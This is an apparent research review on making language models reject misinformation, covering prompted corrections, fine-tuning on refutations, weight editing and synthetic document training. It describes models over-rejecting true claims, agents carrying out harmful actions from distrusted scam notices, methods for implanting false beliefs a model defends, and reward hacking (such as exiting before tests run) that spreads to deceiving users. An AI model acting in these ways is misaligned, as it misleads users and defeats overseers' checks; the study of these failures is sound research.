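I suspect the test overstates how much the briefing helps. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so the model may have told them apart by style. A briefing of this kind also can't help with a falsehood that uses no persuasion, such as the wrong retention period in the French version of an EU directive. And unlike a correction, a briefing doesn't contain the true information.

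### Whether the model believes what it reads

A model may repeat a correction from its prompt but abandon it when a user objects. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, studied how firmly models hold to claims in the prompt, using falsehoods rather than corrections. They placed a false statement, such as that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, in a marked section of the system prompt. The user then asked whether the statement was accurate and objected twice to any answer that supported it.

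The original model, Qwen3-8B, maintained the false statement to the end in about 2 of 320 conversations (0.6 per cent). The researchers also trained the model to treat whatever appeared in the marked section as fact, using documents about roughly 1,000 other false statements, each preceded by the statement in the prompt. The resulting model maintained the false statement to the end in 47 per cent of conversations. After further training that rewarded the model for acting on the statement without mentioning its source, the figure was 55 per cent.

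The 99 per cent figure does not show how often an ordinary model would abandon a prompted correction. The original model already knew that most of the prompted statements were false, and in many conversations it may never have accepted them. The user's objections were also true. With a real correction, the prompt would be right and the user wrong, and the model's weights might support either side, depending on its pretraining coverage. An experiment with true corrections and false objections would be easy to run with the same method and far more informative here.

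In other tasks, the original model sometimes went along with a prompted falsehood. In a separate test, it acted on the statement in 30 per cent of responses, but it did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8 per cent. Sutradhar and Roger count an answer that names the source as a failure, because they want the model to treat the statement as its own knowledge. For a correction, naming the source is usually an advantage. A parent learns more from "According to a fact-check published in August" than from an unsupported "no", and can check the source.

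The researchers also examined the model's internal states by translating them into the words they make more likely. After the original model read a prompted falsehood, these words often included "false" and "wrong". They almost never did after a true statement, and in the trained model the signal had nearly disappeared for false statements too. A model that had learned a myth in pretraining might show the same sign of disbelief when it reads a true correction, even while repeating the correction, but as far as I know nobody has tested this.

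A claim that a model accepts in conversation may also have no effect on its later answers. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) took questions that small models could answer correctly and had a simulated user "correct" the models with a false answer. Llama 3.2 3B accepted the false answer on 300 of 313 questions. In a follow-up with 46 of these cases, the researchers asked the question again and told the model to disregard any earlier claims. It answered correctly in 16 cases with the conversation still in the prompt and in 42 when a neutral exchange replaced it, so the right answer was still in the weights. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in the study showed no clear difference between the two conditions, mostly because they recovered more often even with the conversation in place.

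A true correction that a model accepts in one conversation would probably be just as temporary.

Training like Sutradhar and Roger's could make prompted corrections more persistent within a conversation. A developer could train the model once and then supply any correction through the prompt. But the method makes the model accept whatever appears in the marked section, true or false, so anyone who could write to that section could plant falsehoods that the model would defend. Sutradhar and Roger intend it for research, not for models in public use.

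## Fine-tuning on false claims paired with corrections

To put a correction into the weights instead of the prompt, a developer can fine-tune the model to answer a false claim with its refutation. The claim x is the input and the refutation y is the target. As in most fine-tuning, the loss counts only the target's tokens:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

A training example could pair a user's message, "My sister says the MMR vaccine causes autism," with the target response "It doesn't. Large studies have found no link, and The Lancet retracted the paper that started the scare." If a developer used a fact-check containing the same sentences for continued pretraining, the model would also learn to predict the sister's claim.

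This method trains the model to predict a correction after a false claim, though the correction may still repeat the claim, as in "The MMR vaccine does not cause autism." Slocum and colleagues used the reverse order, putting warnings above false documents, so their model learned to predict falsehoods after a warning.

### Model immunization

In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose making this kind of training a routine stage of model development. They call it model immunization, by analogy with vaccines and with psychological experiments in which people become more resistant to misleading arguments after seeing weakened versions of them.

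Dosage is the share of fine-tuning text made up of false claims and their corrections, ideally 5 to 10 per cent. Labelling means that every false claim comes with the correct information and an explicit statement that the claim is false. Quarantine means that developers store the false claims separately, record each one's source and who checked it, and keep them out of any collection from which a model could learn or retrieve them as facts. The claims should also vary in subject, language and style of persuasion.

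Raza and colleagues write that the training objective should penalise a model for endorsing a false claim. Ordinary fine-tuning has no separate penalty for this, but making the refutation more probable necessarily makes other replies less probable.

The fine-tuning data consisted of 1,611 fact-checked false claims about politics, health and science, which made up 5 per cent of the examples, and 30,609 question-and-answer pairs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The four models tested had 3.8 billion to 8 billion parameters.

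| Average of the four models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection of 200 false claims not used in training | 45.8% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 40.1% | 52.5% |

Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by only half a percentage point on average. In a separate test with Mistral 7B, the rejection rate rose from 47.5 per cent without any false claims to 79.0 per cent at a dose of 5 per cent, 83.5 per cent at a dose of 10 per cent and 85.0 per cent at a dose of 20 per cent. The last two rates differ by three claims out of 200. At the highest dose, the MMLU score was 3.2 points below its starting value.

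A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2 per cent of false health claims, 68.5 per cent of false science claims and 61.8 per cent of false political ones. Raza and colleagues take this as partial transfer to other subjects. Without the same model's scores before training, it's hard to say how much of the 61.8 per cent is transfer.

The bigger problem is that the rejection test contains no true claims, so it can't detect a model that calls every claim false. The training data may encourage this behavior. Every claim in it was false, and the truthful examples were questions about a passage, so the model could learn to reject claims and answer questions without judging whether the claims were true. The improvement on TruthfulQA is some evidence against this. But Namjoo and colleagues showed that the number of negations in an answer helps predict whether it is scored as correct on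 TruthfulQA, and training on refutations could easily change how a model treats negations. Raza and colleagues acknowledge the risk, warning that a heavily immunized model might refuse to discuss vaccines even for educational purposes.

### What the model might learn

Training on the MMR example could teach the model a fact about this vaccine, a habit of checking claims against what it knows, or a general tendency to call claims false. Any of these would make it reject the myth, so testers need to try other claims to determine which it learned.

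| What training taught | Response to the MMR myth | Response to other false claims | Response to "The MMR vaccine can cause a fever" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact | Rejects it | No change | Accepts it |
| A habit of checking | Rejects it if it knows better | Rejects more of those it knows to be false | Accepts it |
| Readiness to say "false" | Rejects it | Rejects more of them | More likely to reject it |

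Fine-tuning can make up for a correction that was missing from the pretraining data only if the model retains that correction. A habit of checking claims depends on knowledge the model already has, so it makes better use of pretraining coverage but can't replace it. Raza and colleagues tested rejection on claims that were not in the training set, so their results don't show whether the models retained the 1,611 corrections.

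### Discrimination and the response criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they give one answer. Let H be the share of true claims that a model accepts, and F the share of false claims that it accepts. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Then

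d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination, d′, is higher when the model accepts more true claims and fewer false ones. The response criterion, c, is the threshold a claim must meet for the model to accept it, so a model with a higher c accepts fewer claims overall.

Raza and colleagues' models accepted 54.2 per cent of false claims before training and 24.0 per cent afterwards. If they had accepted 90 per cent of true claims at the start, a figure invented for this example, d′ would have been 1.18 and c −0.69. If training only made them more reluctant to accept any claim, without changing d′, they would now accept 68 per cent of true claims, and c would be 0.12. The published drop in accepted false claims is as consistent with this outcome as with a better ability to tell true claims from false ones.

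If a model gives ratings instead of verdicts, a tester can measure discrimination with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots H against F for every cut-off. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Lowering every rating by the same amount doesn't change the AUC, because the claims stay in the same order.

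Training can change how readily a model agrees with people without much changing how well it judges who is right. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) describes models trained on a mix of data that included validation-seeking users, then tested on posts by people who might or might not have been at fault in a dispute. The trained models sided more often with people who were at fault, but also with people who weren't (67 to 78 per cent of the time, up from 61), and their ability to tell the two groups apart hardly changed. Training only on false claims could produce the opposite shift, towards doubting everyone.

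### Readiness to disbelieve before and after training

Models already differ widely in how readily they accept claims before fine-tuning. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tested several on 999 claims without any extra training. Qwen2.5-14B rejected 79.5 per cent of the false claims and Mistral-7B only 19.1 per cent, but Qwen was no better at telling true claims from false ones. The other published figures imply that it accepted only about 29 per cent of the true claims, compared with about 93 per cent for Mistral.

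In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) examined how this readiness changes during post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. They compared pretrained and finished versions of six model families on claims checked by PolitiFact. The finished versions separated true from false claims better in every family, so post-training does more than make models more suspicious.

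The researchers attached invented user profiles to the claims and varied the person's job. Their main finding was that two models trained with the open Tulu 3 recipe became slightly more doubtful of people in lower-status jobs, such as line cooks, relative to people in higher-status ones. One of the two started from a base model that Meta had also post-trained, and Meta's post-training had no such effect. The other model, OLMo 2 32B, changed during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example conversations. Before that, it had slightly favoured the claims of people in lower-status jobs.

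The effect is below one percentage point, and none of seven commercial models doubted lower-status users more. But it shows that fine-tuning can unintentionally change how a model responds to the source of a claim. AlDahoul and Zaki searched the 866,138 training conversations and found no single group of examples responsible. A set of corrections in which most false claims came from one kind of speaker might have a larger effect, and searching the data beforehand might not reveal it.

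The commercial models also show why the test should include true claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini labelled 68 to 70 per cent of true claims false when the prompt contained no information about the person posting. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on true and on false claims) implies that they rejected more than 90 per cent of the false ones. The task was harsh, since the models had to give a one-word verdict on short political claims, and some doubt about an unfamiliar statistic is reasonable.

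### Training models to check premises

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, tried to teach models to check whether a question's premise is true. They had noticed that models such as GPT-3 had the knowledge to reject false premises but didn't use it. The models would compare the size of tigers' eggs and chickens' eggs, yet when asked directly, they correctly answered that tigers don't lay eggs.

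Human annotators wrote 2,365 questions with false premises and changed each one as little as possible to make its premise true. For example, a request to list software developed by Edison became a request for software developed by Bill Gates. The researchers then trained models to identify the false premises and explain them. These are the results for MACAW, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters:

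| Training data | False premises identified | Ordinary questions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| 256 pairs | 81.3% | 23.9% |
| 256 pairs and some ordinary questions | 72.1% | 1.8% |
| 1,187 pairs and some ordinary questions | 85.6% | 1.4% |

Even with matched pairs, the model often treated ordinary questions as if they had false premises until the researchers mixed some ordinary questions into the training data. The 1.4 per cent false-alarm rate after that change may be too low, because the test questions came from the same dataset as the ones in the mix, and the model could have learned to recognise their style. Its overall accuracy of 86.7 per cent implies a false-alarm rate of about 12 per cent on the matched questions, which have true premises but resemble the false ones, and that is still much too high.

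The better results that Guo and colleagues found for Tulu 3, whose training included false-premise questions, may reflect the same kind of habit.

Adding a separate checking step can make a model reject too many true premises. In *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Gemini 3 Flash judged the premises of questions about cancer. Without supporting documents, it rejected 93 of 100 false premises but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. It did better on simple facts about people and things, rejecting 92.3 per cent of false premises and accepting 74.0 per cent of true ones. Only about 13 per cent of a sample of 100 real chatbot questions had a false premise, so mistakes on the other 87 per cent matter more to users. When scores were weighted by these proportions, answering questions directly worked better than any of the methods for catching false premises.

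Models that aren't told to look for errors tend to miss them rather than raise false alarms. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, identical except that one request in each pair had a faulty premise. The models noticed 49.45 per cent of the faulty premises and objected to only 0.55 per cent of the valid requests. These models could become much more sceptical before false alarms would be a serious problem. A similar set of pairs would show whether immunization makes a model better at telling false claims from true ones or only more sceptical of both.

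### Choosing the target

The wording of the target may affect how suspicious a model becomes. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) studied training examples that teach models to decline dangerous requests. The stock refusal sentences in these examples encouraged models to rely on superficial cues and decline harmless requests too. Targets that gave only the reasons reduced this problem and rarely made models less safe. Corrections that give the evidence without a stock opening such as "That's false" might likewise lead models to reject fewer true claims, although the finding may not carry over from dangerous requests to false claims.

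Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, tested where in an answer a correction should come. They gave models maths problems that the models could solve, along with wrong equations attributed to a user. Llama 3.2 3B answered about 38 per cent correctly. This rose to about 71 per cent when the researchers inserted the right equations as the first step of its reasoning. Later corrections helped less. Replacing a wrong equation with another wrong one helped little, so indicating that the user had made a mistake wasn't enough.

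They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples in which the first step corrects the user's equations. Its accuracy on problems with wrong equations rose from 85.6 to 95.1 per cent, compared with 88.2 per cent when it was only instructed to correct errors. But fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on problems without misinformation from 98.0 to 95.3 per cent, possibly because every training example contained an error and the model started to change things that were right. Even with fine-tuning and the instruction, only about 80 per cent of its corrections were accurate.

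A model can often work out the right equation from the problem itself, but it can't work out the results of a vaccine study that way. Better performance on equation problems is therefore evidence that fine-tuning improves the use of existing abilities, not that it supplies missing facts.

### Harmful actions after low ratings

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgements with their actions, using 196 false notices from fictional organisations. Of these, 79 asked for payments or login details, and the other 117 gave false information about schedules, locations or procedures. The model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked it to do what the notice called for, using simulated tools that could submit forms, send payments, share messages and add calendar events.

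| Model | Harmful actions on notices rated 3 or lower | Harmful actions on all notices | Harmful actions with no rating step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 75% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 67% | 72% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27% | 29% | 48% |

The models acted on 27 to 99 per cent of the notices they had rated untrustworthy. Asking for a rating reduced harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average.

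These figures partly reflect obedience to the user. When the user forwarded the notice with the necessary details and let the model decide what to do, harmful actions on distrusted notices fell from 67 to 27 per cent, but the models also carried out fewer legitimate tasks. The type of harm also mattered. Gemini refused every request for payments or login details but carried out 48 per cent of the other requests, even though it gave those notices an average rating of just 1.7. A wrong date or location may not look dangerous enough for the model to overrule the user, and the model had no way to check it. The scoring also didn't distinguish between models that acted silently and models that warned the user.

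Making the notices less believable with spelling mistakes and other signs of a scam lowered the average rating by almost a full point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. A short warning about fraud worked better, reducing harmful actions by 8 to 21 points in four of the five models. For Gemini, the warning cut harmful actions from 29 to 7 per cent, but it also cut legitimate ones from 89 to 48 per cent.

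In a separate ratings experiment by Kanaan and colleagues, showing Llama examples of misleading text raised its response criterion by about 0.3 but changed its AUC by less than 0.005. An unrelated message had nearly the same effect. However, the experiment's "misleading" items were a poor test of truth, because an audit of 150 of them found none that was verifiably false.

### Training on false and genuine notices

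Kanaan and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones. For a genuine notice, the target was the action the user requested. For a false one, the target was always the same reply, in which the model takes no action, explains that the message "shows signs of being false or a scam", and advises the user to verify it. They computed the loss only on the replies.

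The test used 204 real attacks from outside the training data (104 claims from fact-checking archives and 100 fraudulent text messages) and 203 genuine requests. The results after training are averages over three runs.

| Model and test | Harmful actions before | Harmful actions after | Genuine tasks before | Genuine tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rating first | 77.5% | 27.3% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
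| Llama 3.1 8B, no rating | 92.2% | 70.9% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, rating first | 86.8% | 15.5% | 97.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, no rating | 93.6% | 43.8% | 97.5% | 99.0% |

Control models trained only on genuine notices carried out 97 to 99 per cent of the attacks. Practice with the tools had made them more willing to act, so training on false notices also had to offset this increased willingness.

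The formula for d′ also works here, with actions in place of accepted claims. With the rating step, d′ rose from 1.2 to 2.4 for Llama and from 0.8 to 2.0 for Gemma. Without it, d′ rose from 0.5 to 1.9 for Llama and from 0.4 to 2.5 for Gemma. These values are imprecise because the models completed nearly all the genuine tasks, but the training clearly taught more than a general reluctance to act. For Gemma, the rating step seems mainly to have made the model less willing to act in general, since without it the model carried out more of both the attacks and the genuine tasks.

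The models may still not have learned to recognise falsehood. In one training pair, the false notice says a university has closed and demands a financial aid form by 5 p.m., while the genuine one invites students to register for a volunteer fair. A model could tell these apart by their urgency and stakes. Many real scams share these features, which would help the training transfer to them, but a calmly worded myth about vaccines may have neither.

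The results without a rating are probably closer to ordinary use, because people rarely ask an assistant to assess a message before acting on it. In that condition, Llama still carried out most of the attacks, and its results varied so much between training runs that the improvement over the control models could be due to chance.

The fixed reply also contains no correct information. Declining is a sensible response to a suspicious payment request, but it doesn't help a parent who wants to plan a child's vaccinations. For the MMR myth, the training target would have to be a vaccination schedule that includes the MMR vaccine at the usual age.

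## Document training, weight editing and unlearning

Fine-tuning on pairs of claims and refutations trains a model to give a particular kind of reply. A developer may also want the correction to affect answers that weren't in the training data. Synthetic document finetuning is meant to do this by training the model on thousands of model-written documents. Weight editing computes a direct change to a small part of the model. Unlearning is meant to remove a claim without replacing it.

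### Building the documents

Slocum and colleagues start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true. One of their claims was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The description supplies background, reasons and consequences so that the documents answer questions raised by the changed fact consistently. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the documents would need to agree on whether a year on Earth would still be as long.

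A language model then lists suitable types of document, such as news articles and textbook chapters, proposes specific documents of each type, writes them, and revises each one. The researchers mix these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and train the target model to predict the next token, as in pretraining. Each synthetic document starts with a short tag that doesn't count towards the loss.

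The web pages and the tag keep the model from bringing up the claim everywhere. Without them, a model trained on a false success story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, could mention the drug in advice about a career in health policy. Even with both precautions, models mentioned the implanted subjects somewhat more often than before.

For a correction, the description would be of the real world. It could cover the large studies that found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, how The Lancet came to retract Wakefield's paper, and what doctors recommend for a child with an autistic sibling.

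The variety of the documents matters most for indirect uses of a claim. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. With the fewest instructions, the documents were just paraphrases of the description. More variety made little difference to direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on tasks and questions that only touched on the claim. So a model trained on thousands of rewordings of one fact-check might correctly answer "Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" and still write a vaccination plan that delays the dose.

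### Editing one association

Weight editing relies on a theory about where a model stores facts. Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron, which turns the internal state at a token into a pattern of neuron activity k, multiplies k by a weight matrix W, and adds the result, v = Wk, to the token's internal state. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat W as a store of key-value pairs, in which the key k represents a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value v encodes what the model has learned about it, including that it is in Seattle.

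"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" examined how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, using 1,000 factual statements. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. The researchers then restored the model's internal states one at a time to the values they had without the noise. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the last token of the name recovered up to 8.7 points on average, and the multilayer perceptrons accounted for most of this effect.

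To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they first compute a key k\* by averaging the neuron activity at the end of the name over several different openings. They then search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing its description of what the Space Needle is. The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the value the editor wants and the one the layer produces before the edit. C, which is estimated from Wikipedia, equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from ordinary text. The superscript T turns a column into a row. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, which makes this a rank-one update. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so k\* produces the new value after the edit.

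The edit also changes the output for every other key k by Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. This number is zero if k doesn't overlap with k\*, but the keys for other Seattle landmarks may well overlap with the key for the Space Needle. One edit may do little harm, but the harm can add up over thousands of edits.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, address this problem by filtering the update. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and compute a projection matrix P for which PK₀ = 0. Instead of adding an update Δ to the weights, they add ΔP, so that

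(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The layer then outputs the same values as before for all the sampled facts. In practice the protection is approximate, because the researchers have to treat small nonzero quantities as zero to leave room for any update. The protection also depends on how well the sample represents everything else stored in the model.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 98.9 per cent of cases, compared with 65.7 per cent for MEMIT, an earlier method. The test set, CounterFact, replaces true facts with false ones. Its measure of success is lenient, because a third answer could still be more probable than either. The edits also had side effects, as the score for leaving similar facts unchanged fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent.

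Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same success rate at 2,000 edits, 99.3 per cent. At 5,000 edits the rate was 49.0 per cent, about what choosing randomly between the two answers would give. Some models partly or almost fully recovered by 10,000 edits, but the researchers could not establish why. At 2,000 edits, the method also worked well on Qwen2.5-3B (99.8 per cent) but not on Phi-3 (48.9 per cent) or Gemma 2 (45.3 per cent), whose layers differ from those it was designed for.

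Edited models often generated incoherent text even when the success rate was near 99 per cent. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell how much of this came from the editing and how much from faults in the published code. Because the success rate is based on comparing the probabilities of two answers, it doesn't show that a model can still write a sensible paragraph about the subject.

Weight editing is better suited to corrections that replace one value with another than to those that deny a relationship. For example, the French version of the EU working-time directive gives the wrong retention period, and an edit could change the model's answer from one year to two. "The MMR vaccine does not cause autism" provides no replacement value, and the evidence for it takes several sentences to explain.

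### How deeply models adopt a claim

Slocum and colleagues compared document training with AlphaEdit and with prompting, using 24 false claims in four classes of plausibility. In most tests, they implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Class | Example of a false claim | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
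| Before the training cutoff | The 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by 52 to 48 per cent | Reports of the event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge of the world |

For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to convince the model of each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split each description into single-sentence facts and edited these into the model one by one.

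The tests of belief depth covered generality, robustness and internal representation. To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks where the claim mattered but was never mentioned. A model trained on the false baking temperature might have to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. The scores exclude answers that clearly fitted neither.

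Document training and prompting both made models use the false claims in most of this work, though less so for egregious claims. AlphaEdit generalised poorly, often implanting one aspect of a story without the rest, and making many more edits for each fact brought no consistent improvement. The stories were hard for AlphaEdit because it updates a link between a short subject and a short object. When a long phrase came before the subject, the computed key represented the whole phrase as well as the subject. The result is weak evidence of how AlphaEdit would perform on a wrong date, but a fact-check is much more like these stories.

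Prompted models often gave up the claim when challenged, while models trained on documents usually kept it. In one test of robustness, an instruction told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text based on the claim. In a third, Claude argued against the claim for four turns, and some models trained on documents tried to convince Claude with details from those documents.

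Longer reasoning didn't help the models find the errors either. Slocum and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B up to about 1,200 tokens to reason and told it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. Larger models adopted the claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. Models trained only on English documents gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

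Belief in egregiously false claims remained brittle. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. Testing the model only on physics problems would have made this belief look deeper than it was.

The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to separate true statements from false ones. After prompting or document training, the probe mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. Prompted claims passed this test but did not hold up when challenged, so passing it is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

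Slocum and colleagues got more mixed results with a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. It detected most of the false claims implanted by document training, but missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Even when the probe detected a claim, the model may not have disbelieved it, since the probe may have picked up the style of the training documents, which used words expressing surprise unusually often.

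Sutradhar and Roger also found that training on documents holds up better than putting claims in a prompt. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim. When challenged, these models maintained their claims more often than the model trained to accept whatever appeared in a marked section of its prompt. They were also better at contradicting questions that presupposed the truth. For a real correction, the equivalent would be contradicting questions that presuppose the myth.

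### From implanted falsehoods to corrections

All these models were trained to replace a truth with a falsehood. A correction does the reverse, and should have an advantage because it fits the rest of what the model has learned. For example, a model can connect the lack of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism with information it has learned about vaccine studies and the retraction of Wakefield's paper. Someone probing the model for contradictions will therefore find fewer. Implanted claims were brittle mainly when they contradicted basic knowledge, which true corrections seldom do. For the vaccine myth, pretraining data also already contains a great deal of text supporting the correction.

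But training in these experiments worked better on claims that were already plausible to the model, which are not always true. The best predictor of success was the probability the model had given to the false answer before training, which explained about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most measures. If a model has learned a myth so thoroughly that it gives the correction a low probability, training on the correction starts with the same disadvantage as training on an egregious falsehood.

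The implanted claims that took hold most easily also conflicted with little in the pretraining data. That data probably contains only modest coverage of the margin in a Kansas referendum, whereas tens of thousands of documents in Dolma support the vaccine myth. Of the 24 claims, the egregious ones were those that had to displace well-established knowledge, and they did worst.

Which argument is right depends on why the egregious claims were brittle. The inverse square law appears in a huge number of documents, and much of physics depends on it. If repetition protected the law, it should protect a popular myth too. But if the law's connections to other knowledge protected it, a myth should be easier to displace, because few true claims depend on vaccines causing autism. Slocum and colleagues' experiments can't separate these explanations. A useful test would be to pretrain a small model on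 an invented myth that is very common in the data but fits badly with the rest of it, then train the model on documents that correct the myth.

Another difference between real corrections and the implanted claims is that documents refuting a myth also repeat it, whereas none of the synthetic documents in the main experiments disputed the claim they promoted. In the closest test of this problem, Slocum and colleagues added warnings to some documents. The warnings weakened belief in egregious claims but hardly in others, so repeating a myth may reinforce it even when the document identifies it as false. However, the documents with warnings still argued for the claim, while a refutation argues against it. One option is to write most of the documents as if the question had been settled long ago, with vaccination advice that never mentions autism, and to refute the myth explicitly in the rest.

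Then there is the matter of scale. Generating 40,000 documents cost Slocum and colleagues about $80 per claim. For the 214,646 fact-checked claims in Guo and colleagues' collection, the same recipe would cost

214,646 × $80 ≈ $17 million

and would produce about 4.3 trillion tokens, more than a quarter of the 15.1 trillion on which the K2 Team pretrained its largest model. A developer could save a lot. Models usually began to adopt a claim after somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and repeating 2,000 documents worked about as well as 40,000 different ones for the more plausible claims. But most of the experiments implanted a single claim, so it is unclear how well thousands of corrections would work in one model.

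### Effects on related claims

A successful correction should also change how the model responds to claims that depend on the false one. If the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism, for instance, there is less reason to give the three vaccines separately.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* examines such effects with a probe. Let μ₁ be a model's average internal state for true statements and μ₀ its average for false ones. The probe scores a statement with internal state x as

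p = σ((μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀx)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that the statement resembles true ones internally. The experiment used two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and three egregious claims from earlier work on synthetic document finetuning. For each claim, 20 related statements should have become more likely if the claim were true. One claim was that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, and a related statement was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025.

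| Model and implanted claim | Score of the claim | Average score of related statements |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, wrong baking instructions | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 |
| 3B, new dwarf planet | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 |
| 3B, mathematics varies by location | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 |
| 8B, wrong baking instructions | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| 8B, new dwarf planet | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
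| 8B, mathematics varies by location | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

Belief in the implanted claim always rose, but in the larger model, belief in the related statements rose in only one case out of three. The smaller model's related beliefs shifted more consistently, although some unrelated beliefs shifted too. By analogy, a correction could change a model's answer about autism without changing its view of separate vaccines.

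The scores are only a rough guide to belief. The invented planet scored 0.94 in the smaller model before any training, so the probe may be responding to how ordinary a sentence sounds. The related statements are also debatable, since a school need not change its curriculum after astronomers find a dwarf planet.

Training on false claims also had a broader side effect in the larger model, shrinking the gap between the average scores of plainly true and plainly false statements from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on travel bookings or helpful conversations left the gap almost unchanged, which is mildly encouraging for corrections, since they are true. But training on mathematics problems also reduced it, to 0.75, so a narrow subject may be enough to shrink the gap even when the documents contain no falsehoods.

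Sutradhar and Roger found something similar with a different test. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and an invented mineral called orrenite. The copies trained on documents about a single false claim were worse at telling the difference than before. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

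### When the stated belief doesn't guide later learning

A model can pass most tests of belief depth and still learn the wrong lesson from later training. Jose and Stastny (2026) studied this in *Shallow Beliefs* using reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model writing code might make its program exit before the tests can run. Models that learn to reward hack sometimes also start to behave badly in unrelated situations, such as by deceiving users or helping with harmful requests.

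Saying in the training prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case can prevent this spread. The model still learns to cheat on the tests but doesn't become worse in general. Jose and Stastny wanted to achieve the same effect in advance, without controlling the later training. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) they had generated, which presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests.

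The document training worked by most measures. The model described reward hacking more favourably than before, and this change carried over to related tasks and persisted under hostile prompts and in debate. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train it on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. It learned to cheat and became broadly misaligned anyway. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined scale of bad behaviour, while models that had learned to cheat without seeing the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36, so the documents apparently made the misalignment worse.

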